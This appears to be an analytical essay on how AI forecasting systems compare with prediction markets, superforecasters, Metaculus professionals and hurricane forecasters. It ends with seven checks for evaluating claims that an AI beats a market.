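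A live test in August 2025 ruled out leakage. On 64 markets that closed within days, the system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111, a difference too small to be significant on so few markets. Without web search, the same system scored 0.361, worse than always saying 50%.

### Interest-rate decisions

In July 2026, the Financial Times compared how well an AI system, the market and superforecasters forecast the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment's summary, the newspaper tested them on past decisions from November 2024 onwards and took steps to stop the AI from using later information. The AI did about as well as the market, and Harford describes the result the same way.

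The AI's explanations suggest why. For the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", and before the September 2025 meeting it listed Polymarket and a tracker of futures prices as its starting points. So this test provides little evidence of what the AI could do on its own.

The test was also small. The Federal Reserve announces a decision eight times a year, so the test covered only about 14 decisions, most of them easy to predict. Before the January 2026 meeting, for example, Fortune (2026) reported that Kalshi put the chance of no change at 99%. When such a forecast is right, its squared error is 0.0001, which leaves almost no room for another forecaster to do better.

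Good Judgment's *Alternative data* quotes an earlier Financial Times article that found superforecasters 30% more accurate on average than futures prices at predicting interest-rate decisions in 2024 and 2025. In September 2025, the superforecasters were 100% sure of a rate cut, while the market's probability was in the low 90s and the AI's was below 90% for a time.

A forecaster can often beat a market that is usually right just by treating the likeliest outcome as certain. Suppose the market gives the likeliest decision a 97% chance before each of 14 meetings and is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who always says 100% will beat the market whenever all 14 go as expected, which happens about 65% of the time. The superforecasters' record covers more than 14 meetings, and Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar* quotes the newspaper as finding them ahead in 2023 as well. They may well have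 a real edge, but there are too few decisions to say how large it is.

Recent results for live superforecasters also come mostly from the company that sells their forecasts. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared their forecasts with Polymarket's on 16 races the day before the election. Assuming a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still undecided, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.086 and Polymarket's was 0.101. Roughly three-quarters of that gap came from Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, where the superforecasters gave Democratic winners a higher chance than Polymarket did. One correct judgment about the national mood could explain all three. The comparison did not include AI, but it suggests that the human benchmark can be more accurate than a market price.

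### Metaculus's bots and professional forecasters

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has the most up-to-date comparison between AI systems and people. Developers enter bots in its tournaments, and ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, answer some of the same questions. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, and the professionals answered 99 of them. The questions ranged from Tesla's deliveries to elections.

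The bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combined the forecasts of the ten best bots into a team, choosing them by their results on questions that the professionals didn't answer. This prevents bots that were merely lucky on the shared questions from getting into the team. For a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts, and if the event happens the bots' score against the professionals is

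100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

If the event doesn't happen, the formula uses the probabilities of "no". A negative score means that the professionals did better.

| Tournament | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
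| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

A score of −20.03 means that where the professionals gave the actual outcome a 60% chance, the bots typically gave it about 49%. At −0.26, the bots would have given it 59.8%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, and the last interval in the table is a rough calculation from that figure. The interval is wide enough that either side could be several points ahead, but the improvement since 2025 is much too large to be luck.

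The professionals' remaining lead may depend on how they work. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, while each bot had an hour and a half. Some top forecasters now also use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), so the comparison is no longer purely between people and machines.

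Newer models and better software around them have both contributed to the bots' progress. Metaculus runs its own simple bots, all with the same short prompt. The best of these came 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but only 18th of 173 in spring 2026, so other developers had learned to get better forecasts from the models.

Larger teams of bots did worse. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals. But adding poor forecasters did no harm in the football crowd that Chen and colleagues studied. The difference may be that bots' errors are more alike than the crowd's, as the World Cup models' errors were.

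The professionals also did better as individuals. In a combined ranking, they took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the first four.

In the Metaculus Cup, bots and people compete against each other on about fifty questions. People took the first two places in spring 2026, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. On 20 August, while the summer Cup was still running, a bot called laertes was first and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

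Luck plays a large part in a contest of this length. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander's July post on Astral Codex Ten, looked at the standings part-way through the summer. Only two people and two bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, and one of Preseen's bots had fallen to 40th. One bot's position in one Cup is therefore weak evidence, but five bots in the top ten would have been unlikely if bots were much worse than the best people.

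Researchers disagree about whether AI will go on to outforecast people. Astral Codex Ten quotes a prediction by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of what happens is random and human forecasters are already close to the limit of what can be predicted. If bots caught up with the professionals and then stopped improving, that would support this prediction. The results so far don't show whether bots will level off there or soon pull ahead.

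All these results concern ordinary questions about whether something will happen by a certain date. Alexander reports that, about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how one party's election win would affect the chance of a stock-market crash. The experts he spoke to thought AI had improved but was still behind top superforecasters.

AI systems and superforecasters have both repeatedly underestimated AI progress, according to Alexander. In summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a list of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it then solved one. One such miss is weak evidence of bias, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest that they share one.

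### Reported trading profits

If AI systems forecast better than markets, they should be able to make money. Astral Codex Ten describes one startup founder whose AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another said their company's AI was beating the stock market by 25%, with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rises or falls, and had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. The post gives no trading records and doesn't say how many others tried and failed.

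We can put an upper limit on the chance that luck alone would produce the first story's result. If every bet were fair, a trader's expected money would never change, so no strategy could have more than a 1/N chance of ever multiplying that money by N. Turning $35 into $2 million multiplies it by about 57,000, so at most one trader in 57,000 would manage it without an edge, and fees make it even less likely. Metaculus's summer tournament attracted 274 bots. Many more people trade with AI than enter that tournament, but probably not tens of thousands who all risked everything on reaching $2 million.

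So luck is a poor explanation if the story is accurate and complete. That depends mostly on whether the founder risked only $35. If he had put in $35,000 altogether, including earlier accounts that went to zero, the limit would be one in 57, and up to about five of 274 traders without an edge could have done as well.

Even a genuine profit of this size wouldn't require extraordinary forecasts, because the winnings were reinvested thousands of times. Astral Codex Ten explains that AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week. Under the growth formula for Kelly staking, multiplying money by 57,000 over 6,000 successive bets requires an average log-loss advantage over the market price of only 0.0018 per bet, before fees. That is about the same as the improvement Goto and colleagues got at one bookmaker from a better way of removing the margin.

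The founder said he couldn't repeat the feat starting with $2 million, because Kalshi had only so much easy money, his AI had taken it, and other people with similar systems were now competing for the rest. This fits how bettors lose their edge in betting markets. It also means that the return on the first few thousand dollars is almost useless for predicting the return on the next million.

Luck is a much better explanation for the 25% gain in shares. The post doesn't state how long the portfolio had been running. If it had run for a year, and returns on such a portfolio typically vary by 15 percentage points from year to year, a manager with no skill would gain 25% or more about one year in 21. If 20 startups tried, the chance that at least one would get such a result is better than even, and its founder would be the one most likely to talk about it at a conference.

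## Which lessons from sport carry over to AI forecasting?

Sport shows how to check a claim that an AI system beats an aggregate of human forecasts, but it is a poor guide to how often such claims will be true. Closing odds on a big football match are among the most heavily tested forecasts, whereas most questions people might put to an AI system have a much less reliable market price, or none.

### The argument from sport

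A sceptic could argue from the record in sport that AI systems will rarely beat human aggregates. Forecasters have spent decades modelling football, basketball and tennis, where they have thousands of similar past events to learn from, results arrive within hours, and anyone who succeeds can make money. Even so, public models rarely predict better than closing odds, and real edges over the market tend to shrink. Elections, wars and new technologies offer far less data, so the sceptic would expect models to do even worse on them.

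The step about data is the weak one, because a shortage of data worsens the crowd's forecast as well as the model's, and only the gap between them matters.

Another problem with the argument is that closing odds partly reflect statistical models, not just human judgment. Professional firms such as StarLizard bet on the output of such models, and large bets move the odds. So when Pitcan's public model lost to Pinnacle's closing price, it was probably losing in part to private models.

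The sceptic has a stronger case on uncertain questions that people actively trade. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) saved the results of web searches every two days for 150 open questions on Polymarket and Kalshi. They left out questions priced below 10% or above 90%. Once the questions had settled, language models forecast them from the saved search results without seeing the market price, and every model was less accurate than the market.

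Part of that gap looks fixable. Where the gap was large, public information the models missed explained nearly three times as much of it as information they misread. Switching search providers changed a model's average squared error by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the models.

### How the settings differ

| Setting | Price | Similar past events | Feedback | Luck in a single result |
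|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major football leagues | Yes, with heavy betting | Tens of thousands | Hours | Large |
| Presidential elections | Yes, with heavy trading | A few dozen | Every four years | Moderate, but shared between states |
| Small prediction markets | Yes, with little trading | Varies | Days to months | Varies |
| Questions nobody trades | No | Often none | Years, or never | Unknown |
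| Hurricane tracks | No | Decades of weather records | Days | Grows with the length of the forecast |

Luck limits how far ahead any forecaster can get, and it hides real differences in small samples. The amount of luck in a test depends on the choice of questions as well as the subject. At the 2026 World Cup, closing odds improved on equal chances by 25%. The opening prices in *ForecastGym* improved on a constant 50% forecast by only 14%, while the prices on ForecastBench's market questions improved on it by 69%. But Dominus found that about half of the ForecastBench questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%, so they were nearly settled. These figures therefore don't show that politics is easier to predict than football.

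### Thin markets

Most prediction markets attract little trading. Le found the median Kalshi market had 47 trades. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026) examined 7,466 markets on that year's congressional elections. Three months before the vote, 87% had either less than $10,000 in bets or very few people holding contracts. The collective is an advocacy group that worries about manipulation, but its figures are consistent with Le's.

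A market can be accurate with few traders. The Jerusalem Post describes a working paper in which roughly 3% of Polymarket's traders accounted for most of the movement of prices towards the right answer. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* reports that people with more than 100 trades supplied 93% of the volume in Kalshi's 2024 election markets. Prices are accurate if informed people find the market worth their time, and a small market gives them little reason to trade.

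Prediction markets can be less accurate than models at forecasting disease. In *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, Dudley and Magdaleno (2026) studied 16 weekly Polymarket markets on American flu hospitalisations, each typically with $15,000 to $25,000 of trading. They compared the prices with FluSight, a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention project that combines many research teams' forecasts. FluSight's combined forecast was more accurate, and the best blend of the two by Brier score or log loss gave the market a weight of zero, the reverse of Pitcan's football result. In measles markets, a simple statistical model that used only past case counts had a log loss about 34% better than the market's.

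Some of the flu prices were plainly wrong. The markets were about a running total, which can't fall, but prices in the earliest one implied a 7.84% chance that the total would end up below the number already reported. Selling 5,000 sets of those impossible outcomes would have earned $392, which is probably too little to interest a professional.

The sample is small, covering one exchange and less than a year of flu data. Dudley and Magdaleno also averaged each market's score over its whole life. They argue that this favours the market because later prices reflect newer data, but the market's early prices may predate the forecasts they are compared with.

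Kalshi's poor forecasts for 24 House districts in 2024 fit the same pattern. Traders bet less than $250,000 in total on those races, and Kalshi's Brier score was 0.241, against 0.192 for FiveThirtyEight.

Small or casual markets are also easier for AI systems to beat. Bridgewater's forecaster did worse than the market price in the busier markets that Alur and colleagues selected. But on 76 ForecastBench market questions, it scored 0.085 without seeing the price, while the price scored 0.096 (lower is better). With the price as an input, the system scored 0.075. Alur and colleagues report a pooling weight of 0.87 on these questions, but they apparently calculated it for the version that had the price, so it is weak evidence of how much the system could add on its own.

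Trading volume is only a rough guide to accuracy. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) examined 1,019 settled markets and found no simple link between poor trading conditions and larger errors. It attributes this to selection, because very busy markets, such as those on big elections, also attract casual and emotional bettors.

### When AI is already in the price

A market price can improve because AI systems trade on it, and the same systems then look worse by comparison.

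Suppose an event starts with a 50% chance, which moves up or down 10 points depending on the polls and another 20 points depending on local news. Human traders follow only the polls, so the contract costs 60 or 40 cents. An AI system follows only the local news and forecasts 70% or 30%. The average squared error is 0.24 for the price and 0.21 for the AI, and the most accurate weighted average of the two gives the AI a weight of 0.8.

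The system's owner then trades until the price also reflects the local news. The price's error falls to 0.20, while the AI's stays at 0.21. The AI now trails the market and has a pooling weight of zero, although its forecasts are as good as before and the owner's trades improved the price.

Nobody has measured how widely traders in prediction markets use AI. *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months* (Chernikova, 2026) reports that hedge funds are testing models there, but an economist quoted in the article thinks parlays account for most of the growth. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues found in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* that the top 1% of profitable Polymarket users took 76.5% of the profits. That fits a market in which a few skilled traders set prices, but it doesn't show how many of them use AI.

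Grossman and Stiglitz's argument implies that the price also won't absorb everything an AI system finds. Markets made up of AI traders may have their own weaknesses. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents traded with one another in a prediction market. As the setting became more complex, the agents struggled to reason about each other's behaviour, which made the market less efficient.

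To test whether AI forecasts better than people, researchers need forecasts from people who neither used AI nor saw prices influenced by it. These are getting harder to collect because some top forecasters now use AI. Researchers can also check whether prices on the same kind of question have become more accurate over the years. If they have, a system that only matches the market price may still be much better than the human traders of a few years ago.

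### Hurricane tracks

Hurricane forecasting has no betting market in which other people's trades would erase a better forecaster's lead. Staff at the US National Hurricane Center use several computer models to produce an official forecast. In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compares the official forecasts with those of Google DeepMind's AI model for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The AI model's forecasts of storms' paths were up to 30% better five days ahead. The model had also beaten the official forecast for most lead times in 2025, so a single lucky season is unlikely to explain its lead.

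Weather data suit machine learning better than football results do. DeepMind's system is a neural network trained on decades of archived weather records, according to the technology news site TechSpot. A Premier League season adds only 380 results, and the teams change every year, while the physics of the atmosphere stays the same. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its three-day forecasts of tropical storms are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

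The AI's lead is narrower on other measures. It only matched the official forecast on storm strength, where a method that combines several models and corrects their biases did best. The Hurricane Center also accepts some loss of accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because people plan evacuations around them. DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell had smaller errors overall but jumped around much more. Part of its lead therefore comes from competing with a forecaster that isn't only trying to minimise error, much as a model can outscore a bookmaker who skews his odds for profit.

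The official forecast can also incorporate the AI's skill, as a market price can. FOX 5 Atlanta's *National Hurricane Center utilizes AI for storm tracking* reports that the center uses DeepMind's model alongside traditional ones. If its staff rely more on DeepMind's model, the gap in accuracy between the model and the official forecast will shrink, and the public will get better warnings.

### Questions nobody trades

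The strongest case for AI forecasting is that it is cheap enough to use where no good aggregate forecast exists. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes asking one system whether respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes and $8 to read 212 sources and estimate a 7% chance. Alexander estimates that a team of superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. For most questions, the realistic alternative to an AI forecast is one person's guess, so an AI system can be useful if it beats that guess, even if it would lose to a heavily traded market.

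AI forecasters are also improving quickly. On Metaculus, the average gap between the bots and the professionals shrank from 20 points to almost nothing in about a year. In 2025, de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but by August 2026 he thought they were close. The pace may not last if extra information brings diminishing returns, as it does in American football.

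Forecasts on untraded questions are much harder to evaluate. A second AI system gave the infections question 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. That agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate. Seven language models also agreed that Portugal would win its World Cup group, and it didn't.

Researchers have almost nothing to score on long-range and unusual questions. For example, Astral Codex Ten asked about an American-Chinese treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. One system put the probability at 1% and the other at 2.2%. By a rough calculation, a researcher would need about 700 comparable events to have an 80% chance of telling those forecasts apart.

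Conditional questions are a further problem, because the condition can be evidence about what caused it. If a party is more likely to win when the economy is bad, someone who correctly forecasts the economy after its victory may predict a weak one even if the party does no harm. Alexander suggests forecasting every combination of the other relevant facts. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a panel of people but feasible for AI. No study shows how well this works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI on *Freeciv*, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) also tests forecasting in simulated worlds. Skill in a game may not transfer to real politics.

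A forecaster's average score may not predict its performance on a particular subject. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that language models' forecasting ability varied widely with a question's topic and wording. Giving the models news articles improved their forecasts on some subjects and worsened them on others, partly because the models gave too much weight to rumours and recent events.

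### A test for any claim

The record in sport suggests seven checks for a claim that an AI system beats a market or another human aggregate.

1. **Record the forecasts before the event.** When Tao and colleagues repeated their searches after the questions had settled, the results all but stated the outcome for up to 92% of them, despite date filters. The choice of questions can also leak information, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains. If a company closed in 2024, people who write questions from later news are unlikely to ask about its 2025 results, so the question itself hints that the company survived.
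2. **Use a price from the same moment.** On ForecastBench, using a price ten days older made more difference than many claimed leads.
3. **Remove the margin.** On an exchange, this means using the midpoint between the buying and selling prices.
4. **Compare the two forecasts question by question,** so that hard questions count equally against both.
5. **Blend the system with the price and report the pooling weight.** If the price is too cautious, correct that before fitting the weight.
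6. **Correct for the number of systems tried.**
7. **Count money only after costs.** Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, note that on leaderboards that turn AI forecasts into trades, every agent lost money, although several beat the market on proper scores.

Suppose a company announces that its AI system beat prediction markets on 1,000 questions. The table shows the average squared errors after each of the first three checks.

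| Comparison | AI system | Market | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| As announced | 0.168 | 0.180 | 0.012 |
| Without 200 backtested forecasts | 0.172 | 0.180 | 0.008 |
| With prices from the same moment | 0.172 | 0.176 | 0.004 |
| With the margin removed | 0.172 | 0.175 | 0.003 |

The company had used week-old prices. It had also treated the buying price of "yes" as a probability, although buying "yes" and "no" together cost $1.06. That price was 3 cents too high, which added about 0.0009 (0.03²) to the market's error.

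If the system's forecast always differed from the price by 10 points, the average question-by-question difference in score would have a standard error of about 0.003 over the remaining 800 questions, so the lead is only one standard error. (Treating the two averages as if they came from separate sets of questions would give roughly 0.010.) The company had also tested 20 systems and announced the best. If all 20 were independent and no better than the market, the best would typically lead by more than 0.005. There is therefore no good evidence that this system predicts better than the price.

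The pooling weight gives a different result. With an average squared difference of 0.01 between the two forecasts, the best weight on the system is

½ × (1 + 0.003 / 0.01) = 0.65

The weight has a standard error of about 0.15, so it is more than four standard errors above zero and is still significant after the correction for 20 systems. A forecast that is as accurate as the price but often differs from it must contain information that the price lacks.

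Gu and colleagues show how to bet on such a forecast. For a yes-or-no question scored by squared error, the trader buys a number of contracts equal to twice the gap between forecast and price, or any fixed multiple of that number. A negative gap means buying "no". Then

expected profit = lead in squared error + (forecast − price)² − trading costs

With a gap of 0.10, the trader buys 0.2 contracts and expects to make 0.003 + 0.010, or 1.3 cents, before costs, which is 6.5 cents per contract. After buying at 3 cents above the midpoint and paying a fee of 1.5 cents, the trader expects to keep 2 cents per contract.

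If only $200 of contracts are for sale near a midpoint of 50 cents, the trader can buy about 367 of them and expect to make $7.34. If each forecast costs $8, the company would expect to lose money on every question. It could truthfully say that combining its system's forecasts with the market's improves on the market's alone, but not that its system beats the market.
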